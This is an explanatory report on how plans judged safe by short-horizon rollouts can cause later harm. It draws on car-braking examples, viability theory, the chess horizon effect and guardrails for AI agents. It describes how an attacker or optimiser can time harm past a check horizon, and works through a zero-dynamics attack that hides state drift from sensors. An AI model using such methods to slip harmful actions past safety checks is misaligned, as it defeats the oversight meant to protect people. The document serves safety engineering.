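# Finite-horizon planning exploits: how a plan judged safe over a short rollout can cause harm later

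## What does it mean to judge a plan safe over a finite horizon?

Finite-horizon planning chooses actions by predicting their consequences over a limited number of steps. Controllers in chemical plants and oil refineries plan this way, as do many robots and some safeguards for AI agents. The same prediction often serves as a safety test. The system simulates a candidate plan for a fixed number of steps and accepts it if it finds no harm. A finite-horizon planning exploit is a plan that passes this test but causes harm after the simulated period. An attacker can craft such a plan, but an ordinary planner can also arrive at one while searching for the best-scoring option, without anyone intending harm.

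### The check

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a broken-down lorry 45 metres ahead. The *state* is the information needed to predict what happens next, in this case the car's speed and its distance from the lorry. An *action* is something the driver can do for the next second, such as brake or hold the current speed. A *transition* is the change in state that an action causes. For example, holding that speed for a second brings the car 10 metres closer to the lorry. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, and a *rollout* is a step-by-step simulation of what would happen if the driver followed it.

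An *unsafe state* is one that itself counts as a safety violation, such as the car touching the lorry. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) leave it to the engineer to specify these states, which might include a robot striking itself or a patient's blood glucose spiking.

Write $s_0$ for the present state, $a_0, a_1, \dots$ for the actions of the plan, and $\hat{T}$ for the simulator's rule of transition, so that $s_{t+1} = \hat{T}(s_t, a_t)$. The finite-horizon check is then

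$$\text{accept the plan if } s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for every } t = 1, 2, \dots, H.$$

The *check horizon* $H$ is the number of steps the rollout covers before the system judges the plan. Suppose the plan is to hold the speed and $H$ is 4. The gap to the lorry shrinks to 35 metres, then 25, 15 and 5. None of these four states is a collision, so the check accepts the plan. A driver who follows the plan hits the lorry halfway through the fifth second.

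The rule checks only four states, and its answer is correct for those four. Bounded model checking, which computer scientists use to verify programs and circuits, has the same limit because it searches for a bad state within a set number of steps. *Software Model-Checking as Cyclic-Proof Search* (2021) calls a program that survives this search "safe within k steps". The search covers every path the program could take in those steps, while a planner's check follows a single plan, but neither result covers what happens after the last step checked. Biere, Heljanko and colleagues (2006) explain in *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* that the method replaces the question of whether a system violates a property with the question of whether it has a counterexample of length *k*.

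Even a very large *k* can be too small. Biere and colleagues mention the binary counter, a device that counts upwards and needs exponentially many steps to show all its behaviour. Suppose a 20-bit counter starts at zero and its only bad state is the one in which every bit is 1. It reaches that state at step 1,048,575, so a check of the first million steps finds nothing wrong.

Passing $H$ steps therefore does not show that step $H+1$ is safe without a further fact about the system. For programs, that fact can be a *completeness threshold*, which *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) explains as a number of steps large enough that any violation would already have a counterpart within it. It can also be a proof that the program has no states left to reach at distance $k+1$. For a car or a robot, the nearest equivalent is a limit, which Thomas and colleagues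 call $H^*$, on how long harm can take to appear once it has become unavoidable.

### Four lengths

"The horizon" can mean any of four different lengths, and people easily confuse them. The table gives each length for a car on a ten-minute drive, with one step per second.

| Length | What it counts | The car |
|---|---|---|
| Length of execution | Actions the system will carry out in all | 600 |
| Check horizon ($H$) | Steps simulated before the plan is judged | 4 |
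| Replanning interval | Actions carried out before the system plans again | 4 |
| Time to harm | Steps until the violation occurs | 5 |

The check misses the collision because the time to harm exceeds the check horizon. Whether the car crashes also depends on the replanning interval. Suppose the car can slow by 5 metres per second every second, so that it needs 10 metres to stop. If it replans after one second, the new four-step rollout starts 35 metres from the lorry and includes the collision, and the car has ample room to brake. If it carries out all four actions first, it replans only 5 metres from the lorry and cannot stop in time.

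Robotics engineers keep these numbers separate for practical reasons. A robot may predict a long chunk of actions, carry out only part of it and then predict again. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the length of the chunk, the part executed and the rate at which commands reach the motors as separate settings. Its example is a robot that receives a command every 20 milliseconds but needs 100 milliseconds to compute a new chunk. New observations do not change the high-level actions until the robot regenerates or interrupts them, so it acts on observations that are 100 milliseconds old, then 120, then 140, even though fifty commands a second make it look responsive.

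The standard way to combine short predictions with a long task is *model predictive control*. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) describes a version in which the controller measures the current state, finds the best sequence of inputs over the next *N* steps, applies only the first input, and then repeats the process from a new measurement. MathWorks, which sells software for designing such controllers, gives 10 to 20 samples as a typical prediction horizon. A controller with that horizon may run for months, although each prediction covers at most 20 samples.

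The term *horizon* is also used for how far ahead a planner looks when it discounts the future. Many planners multiply a reward *t* steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and add up the results, so later rewards and penalties count for less. The weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how far ahead the planner takes consequences into account. It is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty 50 steps away still keeps about 0.5% of its weight, whereas a check with $H = 10$ leaves it out entirely. One system can have both kinds of horizon with very different values. Thomas and colleagues trained simulated robots with $\gamma = 0.99$, an effective horizon of 100 steps, but rolled their model forward only 10 steps at a time.

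### Simulators that machines learn, and agents that use software

An engineer can write the transition rule by hand for a car on a dry road, but this is nearly impossible for a robot arm folding cloth, so researchers train a *world model* instead, a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes the lack of consensus on the term and defines it more broadly, as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, but the narrower sense is enough for planning. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design from Meta. The model takes in compressed camera images, predicts what comes next, and uses that prediction as input for the next one. Repeating this produces a rollout of any length. The planner searches for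 the action sequence whose rollout ends closest to an image of the finished task.

States and actions need not be physical. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an *AI agent* as a general-purpose model that developers have given tools, such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and that pursues goals with much less human help. Its state includes the files, settings and open pages of the machine it works on, and its actions are clicks, edits and commands.

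Harm can take time to appear. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an agent had to set up a project in the programming language Python. An agent with limited reasoning may change the Python version of the whole machine instead of creating a separate environment for the project. The project then runs and the change looks like a harmless upgrade, but package managers and other critical services depended on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. Chen and colleagues point out that most existing safeguards for such agents judge only the current state and the proposed action. In this report's terms, their check horizon is close to zero. A *predictive guardrail* tries to forecast the consequences of an action before allowing it.

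### Why rollouts stop early

One obstacle to simulating the fifth second as well is the computing time it takes. The car's driver has three options each second (accelerate, brake, hold), which makes 81 possible plans over four seconds and 59,049 over ten. Planners test only a sample of these plans because they cannot test them all, and each one tested still takes computing time. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), an earlier world model from Meta, controlled real robot arms while looking a single step ahead, and choosing each action took 16 seconds on one graphics card. A rival model that generates video took four minutes per action, so picking up an object and putting it down would have taken more than an hour.

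The world also changes while the planner is computing. Zholus and colleagues spread the search over several processors and cut multi-step planning with their largest model to a few seconds, which they still do not call real-time. This delay is tolerable for a table-top arm that waits between movements, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in three seconds, which is most of the distance to the lorry.

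A world model that takes its own predictions as input carries its errors forward, so the later steps of a rollout are less trustworthy than the earlier ones. Thomas and colleagues note that one could in principle raise $H$ until it was surely large enough, but more error would accumulate. They tried 5 and 10 steps and found 10 slightly better.

Thomas and colleagues assume that looking a few steps ahead is enough in practice for many tasks. For example, a driver who wants to avoid collisions never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop. A short check can be a good one when this assumption holds and the planner knows how many steps are needed. Problems arise when designers choose $H$ for speed or accuracy and then treat the result as a judgment of safety.

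### Truncation and model error

When a plan passes the check and then causes harm, the check has at least one of two faults. One is *truncation*, where the simulation is accurate but stops before the harm appears. For the car that holds its speed, all four predicted distances are right, but a fifth step would have shown the crash.

In *model error*, the simulation covers the relevant time but predicts it wrongly. Suppose the driver now plans to hold the speed for two seconds and then brake, and $H$ is 10. The simulator assumes a dry road. It predicts that the car will stop after four seconds with 15 metres to spare and stay there, so all ten states pass. But the road is icy, and the brakes slow the car by only 1 metre per second each second. The car hits the lorry just before the end of the fifth second, at about 7 metres per second. The planner had the wrong figure for the brakes, and a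 rollout of a hundred steps would not have helped, because the simulated car would have stayed still for the other ninety.

The two collisions happen within half a second of each other and would look alike in an accident report. One can tell them apart by running the same plan for the same number of steps in an accurate simulator. If the harm shows up, the fault was model error, and if the plan still passes, the rollout was too short.

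*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner on sixteen simulated tasks for a robot arm. The planner imagined five steps ahead and chose the actions whose imagined states came closest to a target. When the real simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly, replaced the learned world model, the planner succeeded 92% of the time with the target five steps away and 41% with the target twenty steps away. The learned model managed 40% at twenty steps, so almost none of the failure at that distance came from bad prediction. The planner still failed this often despite replanning from a real observation after every step. These figures measure whether the arm finished its task, not how often it caused accidents, but they show that perfect prediction inside the rollout gives a planner little information about what lies beyond it.

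Fink gives an example that is more directly about safety, again with exact prediction. His controller looks five steps ahead, replans at every step, and places no special requirement on the final predicted state. It finds an acceptable plan in each of the first five rounds. In the sixth, none exists, because no permitted input can keep the system within its limits.

### How a bad plan comes to be selected

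Most plans that pass a short check are presumably harmless, so it matters how a system comes to pick a harmful one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) says the danger arises "not only exogenously from adversaries but also endogenously from the optimizer itself". That sentence is about model error, but both sources of danger also exist when the rollout is cut short. An attacker who knows or guesses the check horizon can time the damage to fall after it. Chen and colleagues also list attackers as a source of risk for software agents, along with the agent's own limited reasoning, which can produce a harmful choice without much optimisation.

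A planner can choose a harmful plan just by maximising its score, without being designed to cause harm and without any information about where the check ends. Suppose the car's planner scores plans by the distance they cover in the four simulated seconds. Holding the speed covers 40 metres, while holding it for two seconds and then braking on a dry road covers 30. Both plans pass the check, and the planner chooses the first because it scores higher, so the car hits the lorry after the four seconds end.

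## How can a plan pass every checked step when harm is already unavoidable?

Suppose the car is now travelling at 20 metres per second, and an obstacle blocks the road 50 metres ahead. The brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The planner proposes to hold the speed for one second, and the checker simulates that second. The car ends it 30 metres from the obstacle without having hit anything, so the checker accepts the plan.

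A car at speed $v$ that slows at rate $b$ needs $v^2/2b$ to stop, which here is $400/10 = 40$ metres, but only 30 metres are left. If the driver starts braking as hard as possible when the rollout ends, the car reaches the obstacle at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 30} = 10$ metres per second. Slowing by 10 metres per second takes two seconds, so the collision happens two seconds after the end of the rollout.

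The simulation was accurate, so the failure comes from truncation. The last chance to avoid the crash passed half a second into the rollout, when the gap shrank to 40 metres, but a collision test had nothing to detect at that moment. Frequent replanning saved the slower car, which still had room to brake, but it does not help here. This planner gets a new, correct observation after one second, and by then every option ends in a crash.

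### Irrecoverable states

Thomas and colleagues call a state $s$ *irrecoverable* if it is not itself a safety violation, but every sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ from $s$ leads to a violation at some step. The car at 30 metres is in such a state because even the hardest possible braking fails and no other action does better. At 10 metres per second, the car would need only 10 metres to stop, so the same gap would be ample.

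The engineer lists the unsafe states but not the irrecoverable ones. Anyone can recognise a collision from the car's position alone, but recognising an irrecoverable state requires knowing how the car moves, which a learning system does not know at the start.

Other researchers use different terms for the same idea. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) takes its terms from viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within limits. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which a system can avoid failure forever, and a system that leaves it fails within a finite time. The paper points out that a controller that only avoids failure one step at a time may eventually have no permitted move. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the word "unrecoverable" and likewise concludes that an agent needs a guarantee of at least one safe action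 at every later step.

Some safety methods assume that a safe action always exists. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object that even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action when travelling at 100 kilometres per hour one metre from a brick wall.

Two states can both lie within the limits even when harm is still avoidable from only one of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) illustrates this with two runs of a cart balancing a pole, both of which start inside the permitted range. In one run, a backup controller returns the system to a region where the controller can keep it safe indefinitely. In the other, the same controller cannot keep the system from leaving the permitted range.

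### How long the harm can take

An irrecoverable state is dangerous to a finite-horizon check because of the delay before the violation. Thomas and colleagues assume that this delay has an upper limit, $H^*$. From any irrecoverable state, whatever the system does, a violation occurs within $H^*$ steps. The smallest number that fits this description is

$$H^* = \max_{s \text{ irrecoverable}} \; \max_{a_0, a_1, \dots} \; \min\{t \geq 1 : s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}}\}.$$

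The inner minimum is the step at which the violation occurs. The two maxima are taken over irrecoverable states and actions, so they give the longest time the violation can be postponed.

For the car, hard braking postpones the collision the longest, and it brings the car to a standstill in $20/5 = 4$ seconds. If the car has not hit the obstacle by then, it can avoid it by staying put. Any unavoidable collision therefore happens within 4 seconds, and some take nearly that long. If the car starts braking 39.9 metres away, it hits the obstacle after 3.8 seconds at 1 metre per second. Slower cars stop sooner, so an $H^*$ of 4 seconds covers all speeds up to 20 metres per second. For speeds up to 40 metres per second, $H^*$ would be 8 seconds.

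The system and the list of unsafe states thus determine $H^*$. The designer can choose the check horizon $H$ directly, but can change $H^*$ only by changing the brakes, the speed limit or the definition of harm.

### A rule for clearing a plan

Suppose a plan has $L$ actions and ends in state $s_L$, and the simulator is accurate. It follows from the definition that, to clear the plan, the checker must confirm that the first $L$ steps are safe and then find a continuation from $s_L$ that stays safe for another $H^*$ steps.

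If $s_L$ were irrecoverable, every continuation would meet a violation within $H^*$ steps. The checker has found one that does not, so $s_L$ is recoverable, and some course of action keeps the system safe from there indefinitely. The plan's earlier states are recoverable too, because the system can safely reach $s_L$ from each of them. The rollout must therefore cover $L + H^*$ steps in total.

The one-second plan to hold the speed needs a rollout of $1 + 4 = 5$ seconds. Even the best continuation, full braking, ends in a collision at the third second, so the checker rejects the plan. A plan to brake during the first second passes, because the car keeps braking in the continuation and stops 10 metres short of the obstacle.

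The full $H^*$ is necessary. A plan might leave the car travelling at 20 metres per second, 39.9 metres from the obstacle. After three more seconds of full braking, the car would be 2.4 metres from the obstacle and would not yet have collided. A checker that checked no further would accept the plan, but the car would crash in the fourth second.

The continuation is an escape route that the system does not have to take, so the rule differs from checking the same behaviour for longer. Suppose the obstacle is 100 metres away and the plan is again to hold the speed for one second. Holding it for all five seconds would bring the car to the obstacle, so a checker that prolonged the plan would reject it. But after one second the car is still 80 metres away and needs only 40 to stop, so the rule correctly accepts the plan.

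Finding an escape route can be hard when there are many possible actions, and a failed search does not prove that none exists. A common shortcut is to test one emergency manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre works, the plan is safe, but a failure may lead the checker to reject a harmless plan. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a safeguard this way. Before an agent acts, the safeguard simulates the proposed action and then has a backup policy, trained to avoid violations, control the rest of the rollout. If the estimated risk is too high, the agent takes the backup policy's action instead.

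A planner that replans after every action has $L = 1$, so it needs a rollout of $H^* + 1$ steps. Thomas and colleagues likewise advise that the rollout should ideally be longer than $H^*$.

### A controller that runs out of permitted inputs

The controller in Fink's tutorial, which finds a plan in five rounds and none in the sixth, shows what happens when the horizon is too short. Its system has two state variables that behave like a position $p$ and a speed $v$:

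$$p_{k+1} = p_k + 0.05\,v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + w_k, \qquad p_k \leq 10, \quad w_k \geq -1.$$

$w_k$ is the change in speed that the input causes in one step, so the controller can reduce the speed by at most 1 per step. The system starts at position 7.3 with speed 10, and the controller looks five steps ahead. The table shows the result of braking fully from the start, which keeps the position as low as possible at every step.

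| Step | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.30 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.80 | 9 |
| 2 | 8.25 | 8 |
| 3 | 8.65 | 7 |
| 4 | 9.00 | 6 |
| 5 | 9.30 | 5 |
| 6 | 9.55 | 4 |
| 7 | 9.75 | 3 |
| 8 | 9.90 | 2 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 0 |

The position first exceeds the limit of 10 at step 10. The controller predicts steps 1 to 5 in the first round and steps 5 to 9 in the fifth, where the position just reaches the limit. The sixth round starts from step 5, with position 9.30 and speed 5 at best, and is the first to include step 10. Even full braking then gives a final position of 10.05, so no permitted input remains.

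For speeds up to 10, full braking lasts at most ten steps, so $H^*$ is 10 and the controller's five-step rollout was only half as long as needed. A ten-step rollout would have shown in the first round that no plan starting from 7.3 works. Harm was already unavoidable by then, but using ten-step rollouts earlier would have kept the system from reaching that state.

The margin is very small, since full braking from 7.25 ends at exactly 10. Fink also describes a controller that succeeds from what the tutorial gives as the same start because of a condition on the last predicted state, so 7.3 may be rounded. If the true value was 7.25, the system could still recover at the start, but only by braking fully, and the five-step controller made recovery impossible by braking slightly too little in an early round.

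### When nobody knows $H^*$

For a car, $H^*$ follows from the brakes and the top speed. It is much larger for harms that develop slowly. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a submarine that fails to surface and eventually runs out of oxygen. Suppose it carries ten hours of oxygen and sails under sea ice until the nearest opening is eleven hours away. The crew is still breathing normally, but the state is irrecoverable, and the violation may be ten hours off. With one step per second, $H^*$ is 36,000 steps. Checking for a collision with the ice might take a rollout of only a minute or two, so one vessel can need rollouts of very different lengths for different harms.

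Gradual wear can make the delay before unavoidable harm arbitrarily long. Suppose a crack in a machine part grows by at least 1% per step whatever the operator does, and the part breaks when the crack reaches 10 millimetres. A 1-millimetre crack takes up to 232 steps to reach that length, and a 0.1-millimetre crack takes up to 463. Each tenfold reduction in the starting length adds about 231 steps to the maximum delay. Every crack eventually breaks the part, so all these states are irrecoverable, but no single limit on the delay covers them all. The assumption of a finite $H^*$ therefore fails, and no fixed rollout is long enough for every state.

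Massiani and colleagues explain that this is common in smooth models, where a small change in the state makes only a proportionately small change in what happens next. Such models often predict no upper limit on the time to failure, which does not match observation, even when they are accurate enough for control. Real metal has no cracks smaller than an atom, so a real part's time to failure has some limit, but an engineer cannot find it from the crack-growth equation.

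A system with finitely many states always has a finite $H^*$. If the system could return to an earlier state without a violation, it could repeat that loop forever, and the state it started from would not be irrecoverable. The delay in steps therefore cannot exceed the number of states, but this limit is often too loose to be useful. Massiani and colleagues model a satellite on a grid of 401 by 301 states with one-second steps, so the limit is 120,701 seconds, or about 33.5 hours.

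In practice, designers guess $H^*$. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest using prior knowledge of the system or raising $H^*$ until the agent reaches the desired level of safety. The second method works for harm that shows up during testing. If the test episodes are shorter than the delay before the harm, the measured safety can look satisfactory while $H^*$ is still far too small. Sometimes designers can get a number from the safety requirement. In one of Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, on the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent must return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so a violation of that requirement cannot come later than the deadline.

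Random disturbances make a permanent guarantee harder still. If each step carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of an unavoidable failure, the risk over a thousand steps is about 63%, and failure is certain over unlimited time. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) allow for disturbances of any size, so they make no claims about an infinite future. They call a state viable if some policy keeps the system safe for $T$ steps with high probability. A state can meet this definition and still lead to harm at step $T + 1$.

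### Why late harm needs a larger penalty

A designer can also change the score so that the planner avoids irrecoverable states. Thomas and colleagues do this in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards which action to take in each state. In their scheme, a system that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. They work out how large $C$ must be for the penalty to work.

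Let rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalties start. Its discounted total is therefore at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A safe action can earn at least $r_{\min}$ for ever, which is worth $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action wins if the first total is smaller than the second, and rearranging gives

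$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

The term $\gamma^{H^*}$ is the weight that a penalty $H^*$ steps away still has today. With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives these thresholds:

| $H^*$ | $C$ must exceed about |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 151 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 |

The figure for ten steps is small because the system incurs the penalty at every step, starting at the violation. A reckless action can earn at most 9.6 before the violation, and the later penalties total about $90C$, so $C = 0.11$ is enough. With $H^* = 500$, the action can earn 99 before the violation, and the penalties total only $0.66C$. For the submarine, with 36,000 steps, $C$ would need 158 digits.

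The result holds for a policy that is optimal under the true transition rule. A planner that ignores everything after a short rollout does not count a later penalty, however large it is. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by training a value function, an estimate of the total future reward from each state, so that a late penalty can lower the estimated value of earlier states. They also extend the guarantee to imperfect models, provided that the model's set of predicted next states always includes the true one. This condition addresses model error, but the guarantee still requires a finite $H^*$.

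Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth in a different setting, where a single penalty applies at the moment of failure. One of their examples is a robot on a shelf that receives more reward while falling than while standing. With their settings, the penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, and about 295 if it lasts five. Any larger penalty works in theory, but they warn that very large ones can make a learning system explore poorly and make the calculation numerically unstable.

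They advise penalising the earliest sign of unavoidable failure, which here is the step over the edge rather than the landing. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) also observes that a smaller penalty is enough when the signal marks doomed states earlier. But someone must be able to recognise those states, and the engineer lacked that knowledge to begin with.

Another approach removes the discount from the safety part of the score. *Beyond Hard Constraints* describes methods that judge a state by its worst future moment under the best available policy. For the car 50 metres from the obstacle, that moment is when it stops with 10 metres to spare. At 30 metres, the car is 10 metres short of the room it needs to stop, and the score is the same whether the crash comes in two seconds or two hours. Goodall and Belardinelli similarly train their backup policy with a penalty that does not depend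 on when the violation happens. A late harm then counts as much as an early one, but the system must still learn or predict that it will happen.

### Early experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Each earned rewards for moving forward. A violation occurred when the cheetah's head touched the ground or when one of the other robots fell over.

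The researchers compared their method, which used ten-step rollouts, with four safe-learning methods that do not use a model to look ahead. They also compared it with the algorithm it was built on, which is equivalent to setting $C$ to zero and so has no penalty. They ran each method five times on each robot. Their method earned rewards similar to or higher than those of the four safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the violations. The version without a penalty learned about as quickly but violated the safety conditions more often, which suggests that the penalty, and not just the use of a model, reduced violations. Higher values of $C$ reduced violations further but slowed learning.

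These results support the method for harm that arrives soon. A robot that loses its balance hits the ground shortly afterwards, so the tasks suit the premise that a few steps of prediction are enough. None of them involves a slow failure like the submarine's, for which the formula requires a huge penalty, and the trade-off with learning speed suggests that such a penalty would slow learning considerably. The robots still fell during training. The practical algorithm averaged over several learned models, whereas the proof relies on the worst case among the predicted states, which the researchers had found too cautious for the robots to explore well.

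Later methods have reduced failures much further. Eisele and colleagues train a filter that corrects an agent's actions to avoid both failures and regions where the learned model is uncertain. On a simulated walking robot and a cart with a pole, they report at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than with established methods. In four small environments, Goodall and Belardinelli tested a version of their safeguard that is given the true transition probabilities. The agent stayed safe in 95% to 100% of episodes and met the required safety level in three of the environments. In the fourth, it reached 95.1% against a target of 96%, which is within the margin of error.

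## How do plans arise whose harm falls after the check ends?

Chess programs produced such plans by accident, in a game whose rules they could simulate exactly. A typical program of the early 1970s tried out moves and replies to a fixed depth, counted in *plies* (single moves by one side). It scored the final positions mainly by counting pieces, then played the move that led to the best score it could force. Sometimes a program gave away a pawn or even a rook for no visible reason. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, traced these errors to how the scoring interacted with the rule for ending the search, and named the problem the *horizon effect*.

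### Giving up a rook to postpone the loss of a bishop

*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example with a three-ply search, which *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) retells in modern notation. It is White's turn, and a black pawn on b5 attacks the white bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black traps the bishop by advancing another pawn to c4. White can get a pawn in return but cannot save the bishop.

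The program finds this loss when it examines the retreat, so it searches other moves and reaches 1.e5, which attacks a black knight with a pawn. Black's best reply is to take the pawn with 1...dxe5, and White then retreats with 2.Bb3. The search ends after these three plies, and the program counts material. White is a pawn down but still has the bishop. The program plays out any captures before it counts (a routine called quiescence search), but it does not examine 2...c4, which traps the bishop, because that move is not a capture.

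The program therefore plays 1.e5 and loses a pawn. On its next turn it finds the same threat to the bishop and postpones it again with 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for a bishop. Black can then trap the bishop anyway. On the usual scale of 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a bishop and 5 for a rook, the program would have lost 2 points by giving up the bishop for a pawn at the start. The two diversions lose another 3. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

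The failure comes from truncation, since the program predicted every position correctly. The bishop was lost from the start, but the pawn and the rook were not. The program gave them up because its score counted only losses within three plies, so pushing the bishop's loss past that limit made the bishop appear saved.

A deeper search can make the same mistake. Lecture notes in UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) describe a program that searches eight plies and has a trapped bishop that White can capture at the eighth. It should probably trade the bishop for a pawn, which leaves three advanced pawns that may be enough to win or draw. Instead, the program pushes a pawn to check the white king. White has to respond, which delays the capture past the eighth ply, so the program counts the bishop as safe. It can repeat this with its other pawns until it has lost the endgame as well.

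The same cut-off can make a program overvalue a gain. In one of Berliner's examples, White would like a knight on the central square e5, but Black can drive it away with a pawn move. A five-ply search picks a line in which White first exchanges a pair of pawns and a pair of rooks, which takes four plies, and then moves the knight to e5 on the fifth. The search ends before Black can reply, so the program scores the knight as well placed. By the time the program finds the reply, it has already exchanged the pawns and cannot undo that.

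### Opponents who exploited the cut-off

Human players learned to provoke these errors. Friedel, a chess journalist, tested the chess computers on sale in 1983 with a position that White should lose. White's king could capture a trapped knight at once, but Black's king would then have time to support its pawns and win. Friedel instead moved his king away and left the knight under threat. The computer calculated that White would answer the winning king move by taking the knight, so it pushed a pawn to postpone the capture. Friedel took the pawn and kept the knight under threat. A few moves later the computer gave up another pawn for the same reason, and the game was then a draw. If Friedel had captured the knight on the first move, the computer would have had no loss to postpone and would have won.

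In another of his test positions, described in *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* (Friedel, 2020), several programs gave up six pawns one after another to delay the promotion of a single white pawn, although a simple king move would have won. A third test shows that a program can find the right move for the wrong reason. One of the best table-top computers found the knight sacrifice that solves a difficult puzzle, but only because the sacrifice pushed Black's promotion beyond the computer's search depth. When it searched for a whole night, it switched to a losing move.

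Players also used slow threats. Against a program that searched 10 plies, they looked for plans that would succeed after 12 to 20, so that the program would start to defend too late. They also kept the board crowded to limit how far ahead the program could search. A program that can examine a million positions by brute force searches about six plies deep if each position offers 10 moves, but only about four if each offers 30. These tactics had mixed results even in the 1990s, and some of Garry Kasparov's attempts to confuse the computer Deep Blue in 1997 backfired. Today's engines solve Friedel's knight puzzle in a second or two.

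### Why a rare kind of plan can become the usual choice

Suppose a planner can choose among 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, with one causing harm at each step from 1 to 100. A 20-step check removes 20 of the harmful plans and leaves 80 among the remaining 9,980. The check has removed only a fifth of the harmful plans, but a plan picked at random from those that remain has only a 0.8% chance of being harmful.

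Planners choose the plan with the highest score. If every harmful plan scores higher than every harmless one, as can happen when a car covers more ground by braking too late, a planner that compares all the remaining plans will always choose a harmful one. If it compares only a random sample, the risk of choosing a harmful one depends on the size of the sample.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a harmful plan |
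|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 500 | 98% |
| All 9,980 | 100% |

More searching makes the outcome worse here because the planner is more likely to find a harmful plan. A longer check helps the random picker much more than the planner that compares every plan. With an 80-step check, 20 of the 9,920 remaining plans are harmful, so the random picker's risk falls to 0.2%, but the planner that compares them all still chooses a harmful plan every time.

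These figures hold only if harmful plans score best. If the score were unrelated to late harm, the risk would stay at 0.8% however many plans the planner compared. The link will usually be somewhere between these two cases, and designers may not know how strong it is. In chess, the scoring rule itself creates the link. It subtracts a loss that falls inside the search and ignores one that falls just outside, so it rewards moves that delay the loss past the end of the search.

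An attacker doesn't need to search and can simply choose a plan whose harm comes after step 20. An attacker who doesn't know the length of the check can choose the longest delay available, since a plan that causes harm at step 100 passes every check of 99 steps or fewer. But a long delay also gives the system more chances to replan and notice the problem.

### Inputs that leave no trace in the measurements

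Control engineers have studied *zero-dynamics attacks*, in which an attacker alters the commands sent to a machine so that an unmeasured quantity in the machine drifts towards a dangerous value while the sensors show nothing unusual.

A system with two state variables is enough to show how this works. The attacker adds an input $a$, and the operator measures only $x_1$:

$$x_1(k+1) = x_2(k) + a(k), \qquad x_2(k+1) = 0.5\,x_2(k) - 0.7\,a(k).$$

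Without any input, $x_2$ halves at every step and the system settles. If the attacker always sets $a(k) = -x_2(k)$, the two terms in the first equation cancel, so $x_1$ stays at zero. The second equation becomes $x_2(k+1) = 0.5\,x_2(k) + 0.7\,x_2(k) = 1.2\,x_2(k)$, so the hidden variable grows by 20% per step. If $x_2$ starts at 0.01, the attacker can calculate the whole input sequence in advance as $a(k) = -0.01 \times 1.2^k$, without reading any sensor.

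| Step | Measured $x_1$ | Hidden $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 26 | 0 | 1.14 |

If the safe limit for $x_2$ is 1, the violation comes at step 26.

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, give the general form. Let the matrix $A$ describe how the state changes by itself, $B$ how inputs affect it, and $C$ what the sensors measure. The attacker looks for a number $\nu$, a starting state $x_0$ and an input direction $g$ that satisfy

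$$(\nu I - A)\,x_0 = B g, \qquad C x_0 = 0,$$

and then applies $a_k = g\nu^k$. The first condition makes the input multiply the state by $\nu$ at every step, and the second keeps the sensor readings at zero. In the example, $\nu$ is 1.2, $x_0$ is $(0,\ 0.01)$ and $g$ is $-0.01$. Engineers call $\nu$ a *zero* of the system. If its size is below 1, the hidden disturbance dies away. If it is above 1, the state moves along a straight line without limit, so it eventually leaves any bounded safe region.

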